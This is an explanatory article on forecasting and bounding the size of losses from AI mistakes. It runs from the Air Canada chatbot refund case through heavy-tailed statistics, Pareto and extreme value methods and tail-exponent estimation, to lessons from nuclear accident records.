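# Forecasting and bounding the size of mistakes made by AI systems

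## What it means to forecast the size of an AI mistake

Companies now let AI systems answer customers, write software and move money with little supervision, and these systems sometimes make mistakes. Forecasting the size of a mistake means estimating, before it happens, how much harm it could do in money, lives or people affected. Insurers need this estimate to price coverage, and companies that build or use AI need it to decide what a system may do without a human check. The field covers accidents, including those caused when AI agents (systems that plan and take actions on someone's behalf) exceed their instructions, but not deliberate misuse by people. Forecasting is hard because the failures that would matter most have happened rarely or not at all.

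One small, well-documented case is Canadian. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a traveller who had already flown could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

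The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. This hardly matters for the size of the loss, since the same wrong answer from an old-fashioned script would have cost Moffatt the same amount. In February 2023, about three months after the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted the "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The decision does not record how many other travellers had seen the same answer by then. This is a bigger gap, because it leaves the size of the mistake unknown even though the size of the claim is known to the cent.

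Suppose an airline's chatbot makes up a refund rule, and each customer who relies on it costs the airline 500 dollars. The same error costs 500 dollars if one customer relies on it, 500,000 dollars if 1,000 do, and 500 million dollars if a million do. At 2,000 customers a day, the error reaches 1,000 people in half a day and a million in 500 days, so the loss depends mostly on how soon somebody notices. If ten airlines of that size rent the same chatbot from one supplier, the error reaches a million people in 50 days.

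The size of a mistake also depends on what the system has the authority to do. If a chatbot can only talk, an employee still has to approve any refund it wrongly promises, as Moffatt discovered. An agent with permission to pay refunds can empty the account before anyone checks the refund rule, unless the company has set a loss cap, which limits how much the agent can pay out before it stops.

Companies really do use AI much as in the example, with many copies of the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the share of deployments that depend on just three suppliers of underlying models at over 80%. A supplier can also update every copy of a model overnight, which no one can do with human employees, so a defect at one supplier can harm thousands of companies at once. The resulting losses are called correlated losses.

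### Frequency, severity and exposure

Frequency is how often a failure happens per unit of use, such as per query, per task or per year. Severity is how much harm one failure does. Exposure is what a failing system is in a position to damage: the value, people and systems within its reach. In the refund example there was one invented rule throughout, so the frequency never changed. The exposure grew from one customer to a million, and the severity grew with it. (Insurers often use "exposure" for the volume of use, which is a different quantity.)

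Trout and colleagues calculate the expected loss over a year by multiplying severity by the probability of a failure per use and by the amount of use. A chatbot that handles 2 million conversations a year and makes a costly mistake in one of every 100,000 makes 20 such mistakes a year. At 500 dollars each, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars. An agent that makes one 100,000-dollar mistake every ten years on average has the same expected annual loss. A small firm could pay for the chatbot's mistakes indefinitely and hardly notice, but with the agent it would lose nothing for years and then might have to close after a single mistake.

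The multiplication hides this difference because a year's real loss is the sum of the sizes of that year's failures. If failures are independent and average 20 a year, most years will have between 11 and 29 of them. Their sizes can vary far more, and in the refund example they differed by a factor of a million. When a forecast of the yearly total is badly wrong, the likely cause is the severity estimate, or else the assumption that failures are independent.

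Trout and colleagues suggest reading the amount of use from the system's logs and estimating the probability from tests that imitate normal working conditions, until insurers have enough claims to count. For severity, they propose using records of past incidents, the known cost of similar human errors, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail badly. They write that red teaming bounds the upper end of the severity distribution, but this seems too strong, because there may be worse outcomes than those the testers manage to provoke.

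Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. The same report estimates from public data for 2023 to 2025 that incidents with leading AI models roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over the same years, the largest claims grew from a few hundred dollars against Air Canada to at least $110 million in a defamation suit against Google.

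Neither trend is well established. The report calls the incident data noisy and warns that its index combines very different things, including misuse. A sum that a plaintiff demands is not yet a loss. If the yearly number of incidents quadruples, the biggest one will tend to be bigger even if nothing about severity has changed, because there are four times as many chances for a bad one. The report's lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS, notes that some industry figures consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new AI insurance products.

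### Why the average misleads

Here are ten invented losses from one company's AI system, in order of size.

| Loss (dollars) | Running total (dollars) | Losses larger than this one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 200 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 500 | 8 of 10 |
| 400 | 900 | 7 of 10 |
| 500 | 1,400 | 6 of 10 |
| 600 | 2,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 700 | 2,700 | 4 of 10 |
| 900 | 3,600 | 3 of 10 |
| 1,400 | 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
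| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 of 10 |
| 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 of 10 |

The mean loss, the total divided by the number of losses, is 100,000 dollars. The median, which has half of the losses below it and half above, is 650 dollars. No loss in the table is close to the mean. The median describes a typical loss quite well but is useless for deciding how much money to keep in reserve.

A quantile extends the idea of the median to shares other than half. The 90% quantile is the amount that nine in ten losses do not exceed, which in the table is 5,000 dollars. Insurers and banks call a high quantile like this "value at risk". It marks where the worst tenth of losses begins but does not show how bad that tenth is, which in the table is 990,000 dollars. Exceedance probability is the chance that a loss is larger than a chosen amount. In the table, it is three in ten for 1,000 dollars and one in ten for 5,000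 dollars.

Counting past losses underestimates the chance of a loss larger than any on record. No recorded loss exceeds 990,000 dollars, so the count puts that chance at zero, which cannot be right. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the same mistake in an engineer who builds a levee only as high as the worst recorded flood, forgetting that this flood was itself higher than any before it.

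The mean of a short log can also be far too low, because the log may not include a rare, large loss. Suppose that the 990,000-dollar loss occurs once in every hundred failures and that the company has logged only ten. There is about a 90% chance that the log lacks that loss, in which case its mean will be roughly 1,100 dollars, when the true mean is 11,000. Real data can behave like this. Taleb calculates that 92% of observations fall below the true mean in data that follow the 80/20 rule. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper on how the field should weigh evidence, likewise criticizes mainstream AI evaluations for reporting average performance, because an excellent average can conceal rare, severe failures.

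Human height has a thin tail, which means that extreme values stay close to the rest. Cooke and Nieboer (2011), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, ask the reader to imagine that the tallest person they have ever met was 2 metres tall. The next person to beat that might measure 2.1 metres, and certainly won't measure 4. Hurricane damage has a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but frequent enough to make up much of the total. Until 2005 the costliest hurricane in the United States was Andrew, at 41.5 billion dollars. The next record-holder, Katrina, cost 91 billion. Insurance claims often have heavy tails too, and Cooke and Nieboer cite the industry's rule of thumb that 20% of claims account for 80% of the money.

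Whether losses are thin-tailed or heavy-tailed changes what a bad year looks like. Taleb writes that if two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if they have a combined wealth of 36 million dollars, the most likely split is nearly all of it for one and about a thousand dollars for the other. Likewise, a bad year with thin-tailed losses consists of many moderate failures, which a company can anticipate, while a bad year with heavy-tailed losses usually consists of one very large failure.

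Forecasters can be tempted to discount an extreme loss as a freak event. The actuaries who set rates for the US government's flood insurance gave the results of 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, a weight of 1% in their historical average so that they would not overwhelm the results of earlier years. For some losses, even the true mean is in doubt. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) describes large marine liability claims whose tail exponent, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, is so close to 1 that the mean may be infinite.

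It is not yet known whether the sizes of AI mistakes are thin-tailed, like height, or heavy-tailed, like hurricane losses. Trout and colleagues say only that the losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the worst cases. The refund example gives some reason to expect this, because the loss was the cost per customer multiplied by the customers per day, the number of copies and the days until discovery. If each of these four factors can vary tenfold, the loss can vary ten-thousandfold.

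### When the past stops being a guide

All of this assumes that future losses come from the same source as past ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone gathered data and the conditions they are forecasting. It can occur even if the failure itself stays the same. Cooke and Nieboer had to divide US flood claims by local income because the amount of property exposed to flooding had grown so much between 1980 and 2008 that raw dollar figures from different years were not comparable.

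With AI, the system changes as well as its surroundings. A company might collect two years of reliable figures on a chatbot that quotes refund rules, then give the same chatbot permission to pay refunds. It may still give wrong answers as often as before, but the old severity figures are useless, and collecting more of them would not help, because they come from a period when an employee could catch a mistake before any money was paid.

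Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they conclude that models built on past insurance claims will always lag behind. Customers also alter their AI systems between buying a policy and renewing it. The position paper *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) defines a catastrophic failure as a plan that looks close to optimal in the system's model of the world but turns out very differently in the real one. This definition covers only part of the problem, because a system can also fail badly in familiar conditions.

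### One event or a range of sizes

Someone who asks "Can anyone forecast the next big AI failure?" may be asking about its timing, its size, or the range of sizes a company or government should plan for. People often confuse these questions, so an expert who answers "no" about timing can seem to have answered "no" to all three.

Earthquake science distinguishes predictions from forecasts. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reserves the word "prediction" for a statement of when and where an earthquake will happen and how large it will be. USGS says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake in this sense, and it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. Seismologists can produce a forecast, which the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ* describes as the probability of an earthquake "of a given size or larger" in some area, usually over several decades.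 This is an exceedance probability. It does not help a family decide whether to sleep outdoors tonight, but it is very useful to an engineer. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network explains that forecasts of how hard the ground is likely to shake over 50 years inform how to build in a given place.

Most methods for estimating the size of AI mistakes produce a range of possible losses. An airline cannot predict when its AI refund agent will fail or how much the failure will cost, but it can try to estimate the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded this year. It can then decide whether to hold that much in reserve, insure against it or remove some of the agent's permissions. Such estimates are sometimes attempted even when data are lacking. Albrecher and Beirlant mention that insurers sometimes have to price a risk without any data on that particular risk, and that where data are thin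 they combine records of related risks with expert opinion.

Such a forecast is hard to check. If the airline puts the 1% figure at a million dollars and loses two million the next year, the forecast may still have been sound, since losses should exceed the figure in about one year in a hundred. The usual remedy is to check many forecasts together. If a hundred companies each publish a sound figure, about one company a year should exceed its own. But if all hundred use the same model, they may all stay within their figures for decades and then all exceed them in the same week.

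## What mathematics allows when large losses are rare

A company that wants to know how large a loss to expect once in a hundred years rarely has a hundred years of records. It has to fit a curve to the losses it has recorded and extend that curve to larger ones. Mathematics narrows the choice of curves considerably, but the answer still depends on the tail exponent, alpha, which is hard to measure when large losses are rare.

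### The Pareto law

The simplest curve for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto law. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, trace it to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it for incomes in 1895, and note that actuaries have applied it to large insurance losses since the 1920s. It gives the exceedance probability directly:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−alpha)

Here X is the loss, m is the smallest loss the law covers, and x is any amount from m upwards. Doubling x divides the probability that X exceeds x by 2^alpha, no matter how large x is. When alpha is 1, losses above 2 million dollars are half as common as losses above 1 million, and losses above 2 billion are half as common as losses above 1 billion.

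If m is 1 million dollars, the chance that a loss exceeds 1 billion dollars is about 0.00003 when alpha is 1.5, 0.001 when alpha is 1.0, and 0.008 when alpha is 0.7. Lowering alpha from 1.5 to 0.7 makes a loss that large about 250 times as likely.

These figures describe only the severity of failures. The chance of a large loss in a given year also depends on how often failures happen, which *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risks from the most advanced AI systems, models separately. If an industry has 50 independent failures a year that each cost more than 1 million dollars, the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss that year is about 0.2% at alpha 1.5, 5% at 1.0 and 33% at 0.7. Doubling the number of failures at most doubles these chances, so a moderate error in the frequency matters much less than a moderate error in alpha.

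### When the mean is infinite

The mean loss is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. The table splits this sum into tenfold bands, again with m at 1 million dollars, and shows how much each band contributes to the mean in millions of dollars.

| Size of loss (dollars) | alpha = 1.5 | alpha = 1.0 | alpha = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million to 10 million | 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
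| 10 million to 100 million | 0.65 | 2.30 | 4.63 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.21 | 2.30 | 9.25 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 0.06 | 2.30 | 18.45 |
| All bands together | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |

Losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band before and 10^alpha times as rare. At alpha 1.5, losses become rarer faster than they grow, so each band adds less to the mean than the one before, and the mean comes to alpha × m/(alpha − 1), or 3 million dollars. At alpha 1.0, size and rarity cancel exactly, so every band adds another 2.3 million dollars and the sum grows without limit. Below 1, each band adds more than the last.

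A simple calculation can produce random numbers with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest picking a number at random between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by it. Every result is finite and half are below 2, but the results follow a Pareto law with m and alpha both equal to 1, so their mean is infinite. Chen and Wang also collect published estimates of alpha below 1 for real losses, including those from nuclear accidents and cyber incidents.

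The average of a company's recorded losses is always finite, even if the true mean is infinite. If the true mean is finite, the average approaches it as the number of records grows, by the law of large numbers. If the true mean is infinite, the average grows without limit. With m at 1 million dollars and alpha at 1.0, the typical average rises by about 2.3 million dollars each time the number of recorded losses grows tenfold. With alpha at 0.7, the same tenfold growth multiplies the typical average by about 2.7. A company that saw its average loss rise this way might conclude that its AI system was getting worse, even though the system had not changed.

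An alpha slightly above 1 is hardly better in practice. At 1.1 the mean exists and equals 11 million dollars, but halving the typical error of the average takes about 2,000 times as many losses, compared with four times as many when losses are thin-tailed.

One way to check whether losses have a finite mean is to compare the largest loss with the total. Charpentier and Flachaire cite a theorem that the mean is finite exactly when the largest loss becomes a negligible share of the total as losses accumulate. Among the ten invented losses in the earlier table, the largest made up 99% of the total. That is a warning sign of an infinite mean but not proof, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of losses grows without limit. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean model generated a real data set, even when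 such a model fits best.

### Extreme value theory

Real losses need not follow the Pareto law, but a few standard curves describe the extremes of very different kinds of data. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, explains why. It resembles the central limit theorem, under which the averages of many independent quantities with finite variance tend towards the bell-shaped normal curve.

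Suppose a company records only its largest loss each year. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed form as the number of losses per year grows, that form must be one of three limit laws. The Weibull law typically covers losses with an upper limit, the Gumbel law covers unbounded losses with thin tails, and the Fréchet law covers heavy tails of the Pareto kind. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) dates the theory to work by Maurice Fréchet in 1927, which Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett extended in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko in 1943.

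A Pareto loss stays at or below x with probability 1 − (x/m)^(−alpha), so the largest of n independent losses does so with that probability raised to the power n. If we measure x in units of m × n^(1/alpha), writing x = m × n^(1/alpha) × z, the probability becomes (1 − z^(−alpha)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−z^(−alpha)), which is the Fréchet law.

The rescaling also implies that the largest of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/alpha). With 100 losses of at least 1 million dollars each, the median of the largest loss is about 28 million dollars at alpha 1.5, 145 million at 1.0 and 1.2 billion at 0.7.

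Using only the yearly maximum wastes data, because the second-worst loss of a bad year may be larger than the worst loss of a good one. Most analysts therefore keep every loss above some high threshold u and study the excess, the amount by which each loss passes u. In the 1970s James Pickands and, separately, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that for a very wide class of distributions the excesses approach one family of curves as u rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

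P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + xi × y/sigma)^(−1/xi)

The scale sigma stretches the curve, and xi sets its shape. If xi is positive, the tail is heavy and alpha equals 1/xi. As xi approaches zero, the curve becomes the thin-tailed exponential, exp(−y/sigma). If xi is negative, the excess cannot be larger than sigma/|xi|. The plain Pareto law is the special case in which sigma equals xi × u.

A company with 1,000 logged losses might set the threshold u at 1 million dollars and find 50 losses above it. It fits sigma and xi to those 50 excesses, then multiplies the fitted curve by 5%, the share of losses above the threshold. If the fitted curve is a plain Pareto law with alpha at 1, the chance that any one failure costs more than 1 billion dollars is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. The company can calculate this chance even if its largest recorded loss is far below 1 billion dollars.

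The theorems assume that the losses are independent, or only weakly dependent, and come from one unchanging distribution. Correlated losses from a shared model violate the first assumption, and updating the model can violate the second. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to a model's outputs rather than to money, but this use relies on the same assumptions.

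Choosing the threshold is hard in practice. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the generalised Pareto curve may not describe the losses above a low threshold well, but raising the threshold to improve the approximation leaves fewer losses to work with. Chen and Wang mention a rough rule of using the top 1% to 5% of the sample. Charpentier and Flachaire warn that the Pareto law may hold only above the 99.9% quantile, and a log of 1,000 losses has about one loss in that range.

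Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, try to avoid having the analyst choose the threshold. Their algorithm fits one curve to the ordinary losses, a generalised Pareto curve to the extreme ones and a short connecting curve between them, and it sets the threshold as part of the fit. This makes the result easier to reproduce, but the threshold now depends on whether those three curves are the right ones.

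### Estimating the tail exponent

The usual way to estimate alpha from losses above a threshold is the Hill estimator. For k losses x1 to xk above u, it is

alpha ≈ k / [ln(x1/u) + ln(x2/u) + … + ln(xk/u)]

The formula works because, under the Pareto law, the logarithm of x/u has a mean of 1/alpha. If u is 1 million dollars and there are five losses of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 30 million, the logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 3.40. They add up to 6.07, so the estimate of alpha is 5/6.07, or 0.82. Using logarithms makes the estimate much less sensitive to one very large loss than the average is. If the largest loss had been 300 million instead of 30 million, the average loss would have risen from 7.7 to 61.7 million, but the estimate of alpha would only have fallen to 0.60.

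Charpentier and Flachaire give the estimator's standard error, the typical size of its random error, as about alpha divided by the square root of k. With 50 tail events and an estimate of 1.0, the standard error is 0.14 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.28. If m is 1 million dollars, the chance that a loss exceeds 1 billion dollars is 0.0068 at the lower end of the interval and 0.00015 at the upper end, so the first is nearly 50 times the second. For a loss above 1 trillion dollars, it is about 2,000 times.

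The interval also includes values on both sides of 1, so a company cannot tell from 50 tail events whether the mean is finite. If the true alpha were 1.1, it would need more than 450 tail events to expect an interval that excludes 1. If only one loss in twenty is a tail event, it would have to record over 9,000 losses to get that many.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes an exact Pareto law above the threshold. If the law holds only approximately, the estimate can be biased, and Charpentier and Flachaire call the Hill estimator dangerous in such cases. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many thresholds and look for a flat stretch. In Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, the estimate settles near 0.85. Other data never produce a flat stretch, and statisticians call the resulting plots "Hill horror plots".

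The choice of estimator adds further uncertainty. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) count more than 100 estimators of the tail exponent. On the same records of cyber losses, different methods gave insurance premiums that ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable. Peters and colleagues also tested estimators that leave out some of the largest reported losses, because those sums may never have been paid. Records of AI losses have the same problem if they include sums that plaintiffs have only demanded, and the few largest entries affect the tail estimate most.

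### Curves that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The main alternative to the Pareto curve is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve. A log-normal always has a finite mean. It arises when many independent factors multiply, so it would be a natural guess for the refund example, where the loss was a product of four factors. On a chart of exceedance probabilities with logarithmic scales on both axes, a Pareto curve is a straight line and a log-normal bends downwards, but over a short range the bend can be too slight to notice.

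The table compares two hypothetical loss distributions. The first is a log-normal with a median of 10,000 dollars, in which 5% of losses exceed 1 million dollars. The second is a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 million dollars and has an alpha of 1. All the probabilities in the table assume that the loss exceeds 1 million dollars.

| Chance that the loss exceeds | Pareto | Log-normal |
|---|---:|---:|
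| 10 million dollars | 10% | 14% |
| 100 million dollars | 1% | 1% |
| 1 billion dollars | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 10 billion dollars | 0.01% | 0.0008% |
| 100 billion dollars | 0.001% | 0.00001% |

A company with 50 losses above 1 million dollars should expect about five of them to exceed 10 million under the Pareto curve and about seven under the log-normal. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the company has no good way to choose between the curves. But their probabilities for a loss above 10 billion dollars differ by a factor of 12, and for a loss above 100 billion by a factor of more than 100.

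Extreme value theory separates log-normal from Pareto losses only in the limit, where the maxima of log-normal losses follow the Gumbel law and those of Pareto losses follow the Fréchet law. At any threshold a company could use, both tails can look heavy.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) ran into the same problem with real data in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*. Terrorist attacks are deliberate, unlike AI accidents, but their death tolls can be analysed in the same way. Clauset and Woodard started from 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, left out the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, and fitted several curves to the attacks that had killed at least ten people. A statistical test could not distinguish the Pareto curve from the log-normal. But each attack had a 27-in-a-million chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll they used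 for New York, under the Pareto curve, and a 9-in-a-million chance under the log-normal. Over the whole period, the chance of at least one such attack was 30% under the Pareto curve and 11% under the log-normal. The deadliest attack left in the data had killed about 500 people, so the per-attack probabilities already differed threefold at a death toll less than six times the largest in the data.

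The 90% interval around the Pareto estimate also depended on the threshold. It ran from 20% to 41% with the threshold fixed at ten deaths, and from 18% to 67% when Clauset and Woodard estimated the threshold from the data. They reported each curve's result separately because averaging the results could have hidden the uncertainty about the tail and made the intervals too narrow.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) sets out a procedure for such cases. An analyst fits a power law (the general name for Pareto-like curves), checks whether the data could plausibly have come from it, and then compares it with rival curves. Skipping the comparison can be a serious mistake. Claims of power laws had been common in research on networks, but when *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) compared curves for the number of connections in many real networks, the log-normal fitted at least as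 well as the power law in 88% of the data sets.

### A largest possible loss

Chen and Wang accept that no loss can exceed all the money in the world, so the true mean must be finite. But they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better, and that imposing a maximum loss can give unstable or misleading results.

Suppose that m is 1 million dollars and that any loss above some maximum counts as the maximum. At alpha 1.5, the mean is 2.9 million dollars if the maximum is 1 billion and 3.0 million if it is 1 trillion, so the choice of maximum hardly matters. At alpha 1.0, the same change nearly doubles the mean, from 7.9 million to 14.8 million. At alpha 0.7, it raises the mean from 24 million to 208 million. Setting a maximum makes the mean finite, but when alpha is this low, the mean depends mostly on someone's guess about the largest possible loss.

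The maximum loss is easy to guess for some systems. A refund agent that can draw on only one account cannot pay out more than the account holds, although it may cause other kinds of harm. It is much harder to name a maximum for a model that gives medical or engineering advice to millions of people. Where there is no useful natural maximum, a contract or a loss cap can set one. Dacorogna and colleagues note that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, offer only limited cover for risks with an alpha of 1 or less. The limit makes their mean payout finite, but someone else still bears the losses above it.

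### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at 99% marks where the worst 1% of losses begins. Expected shortfall at 99% is the mean of those worst losses. For Pareto losses at a confidence level p, the formulas are

Value at risk = m × (1 − p)^(−1/alpha)

Expected shortfall = value at risk × alpha/(alpha − 1), if alpha is above 1

The table gives both at 99%, with m at 1 million dollars.

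| alpha | Value at risk (dollars) | Expected shortfall (dollars) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 22 million | 65 million |
| 1.1 | 66 million | 724 million |
| 1.0 | 100 million | infinite |
| 0.7 | 720 million | infinite |

At alpha 1.5, expected shortfall is three times value at risk at every confidence level. If a company's loss has already passed 1 billion dollars, its expected total loss is therefore about 3 billion. At alpha 1.1, the multiple is eleven. At 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite, because the worst 1% of losses has an infinite mean, as does the whole distribution. Software will still print a figure, since the average of the worst recorded losses is always finite, but that figure will tend to keep rising as more losses come in.

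Value at risk is an incomplete measure, but reporting it alone is tempting because it always exists. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that when systems are combined, their expected losses add up whether or not their failures are linked, but anything beyond the mean depends on how they are linked. Trout and colleagues warn that diversification fails entirely when tails are heavy enough, so pooling may not help.

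*R-BED* also asks for a "stressed loss", the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. Calculating it requires no probability or estimate of alpha. It can show whether a company would survive the scenario, but not how likely the scenario is or whether a worse one exists.

### A threshold model of AI failure

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mechanism to explain why losses from AI failures might have heavy tails. The model describes an AI system by one number, its state, which might measure how far its behaviour has drifted from what people want. The state depends on a control parameter that varies at random. Perrier doesn't specify the parameter but suggests computing resources, the system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on it. Below a critical value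 of the parameter, the state and the loss both stay close to zero. If the parameter exceeds that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, causing a loss that grows with the distance.

The general result assumes that the new state goes to infinity as the parameter approaches the critical value from above. Losses are therefore largest when the parameter only just passes the critical value. Suppose that the loss is 1 million dollars divided by the distance past the critical value, and that this distance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Dividing a constant by such a random number gives a Pareto law with an alpha of 1, so the mean loss is infinite. If the loss grows with the inverse square of the distance, alpha is 0.5.

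Perrier's own derivation does not quite establish this result. The theorem equates the chance of a loss above y with the chance that the parameter exceeds its critical value by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. Enormous losses would then be almost as likely as the parameter exceeding its critical value at all, which cannot be true if every loss is finite. Under the paper's assumption, the largest losses should occur when the parameter exceeds its critical value by less than this margin.

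The paper's working example, a fold, does not satisfy the assumption either. A fold is a standard form from catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies sudden jumps. In a fold, the new state grows with the square root of the parameter's distance past the critical value, so a narrow crossing does little harm and a huge loss requires the parameter to go very far past that value. Whether the losses have a heavy tail then depends on how the parameter varies. If the parameter follows a normal distribution and the loss is proportional to the state, the tail is thin.

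Perrier presents the model as a toy, does not test it on data, and does not identify a critical parameter in any real AI system. Perrier advises looking for critical parameters, monitoring them and keeping them well away from their thresholds. This would be sensible whatever the shape of the tail, because a company that knew the threshold could stop the system before the parameter reached it, without estimating alpha.

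## What accident records of other technologies show

AI systems have not yet produced enough large losses to estimate alpha, but other technologies have. The nuclear industry has had costly accidents since the 1940s, and thousands of cyber incidents have a known cost. These records show how heavy the tail of a technology's losses can be and how far experts' advance estimates were from what happened. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI.

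### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014. They counted any unintended event that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of damage, including events at mines and enrichment plants and during fuel transport, as well as at reactors. They calculated the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars by adding up destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims. They added $6 million for each death, the low end of the values that US agencies place on a life. Any such price is contentious, but without one they could not have ranked an accident that killed workers against one that only ruined a reactor.

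Small nuclear accidents often go unreported, so Wheatley and colleagues based their analysis on accidents that cost more than 20 million dollars. The fitted rate was about 16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in 1970 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It dropped after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, then levelled off at 2 to 3 per 1,000 by 2014. With 388 reactors running, that is about one such accident a year.

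Among nuclear accidents above the threshold, the median loss fell from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Losses after 1980 fit a Pareto law with an alpha of about 0.55, which implies an infinite mean. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cost about 166 billion dollars, close to 60% of the total damage from all 174 accidents.

Leaving Fukushima out of the Hill estimator would raise alpha only to about 0.59. With all 59 accidents above the threshold after 1980, the standard error is about 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.69. If the Pareto law holds, the mean is almost certainly infinite.

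Wheatley and colleagues suspect that the change was a response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The industry improved safety afterward and probably also reported more small accidents, which would lower the median even if no accident became cheaper. The researchers also raise the possibility that better controls suppress small failures but lead to occasional larger ones, though they cannot tell from their data whether this is true.

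An earlier analysis, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012), found no such change. It divided 99 nuclear accidents into three periods, separated by Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The accident rate fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but accident sizes did not differ significantly between the periods, and alpha was about 0.7 overall. The two studies disagree on whether the tail became heavier, but neither found that decades of safety work had made it thinner.

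A simple model by Sornette and colleagues suggests how this could happen. An accident starts small and meets a series of safety barriers, and each barrier that fails multiplies the damage. Suppose that every barrier fails with probability b and that every failure multiplies the damage by L. Damage of about L^n times the original then requires n failures in a row, which has probability b^n. This gives a tail of the Pareto kind with

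alpha = ln(1/b) / ln(L)

If one barrier in five fails and each failure multiplies the damage by ten, alpha is 0.70. Preventing half of the initial mishaps would halve the number of accidents of every size and leave alpha unchanged. To raise alpha above 1, engineers would have to make the barriers fail less often than one time in ten, or make each failure less damaging.

### Dragon kings

A Pareto law with an alpha of 0.55 already allows for enormous accidents, but Wheatley and colleagues argue that the very largest exceed even this curve. They call these events "dragon kings", kings because of their size and dragons because they have a different origin from other events. Under a Pareto law, a huge accident is a small one that kept growing, but a dragon king needs some extra mechanism, such as a cascade of failures that operators can no longer control.

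The main evidence is that the four largest radiation releases in the data, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, sit close together between 7 and 8 on the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as much radiation released. If releases follow a Pareto law, their magnitudes follow an exponential curve and should thin out steadily rather than cluster at the top.

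Wheatley and colleagues fitted two models to the 15 accidents with a magnitude above 3.5. One was an exponential curve, and the other added a bell-shaped cluster of large events, with its center estimated at about 7.7. They compared the models with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the data are under the more complicated model. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that an improvement at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if there were no cluster. The evidence was weaker for financial losses, where tests on the three costliest accidents after 1980 gave p-values of around 0.1.

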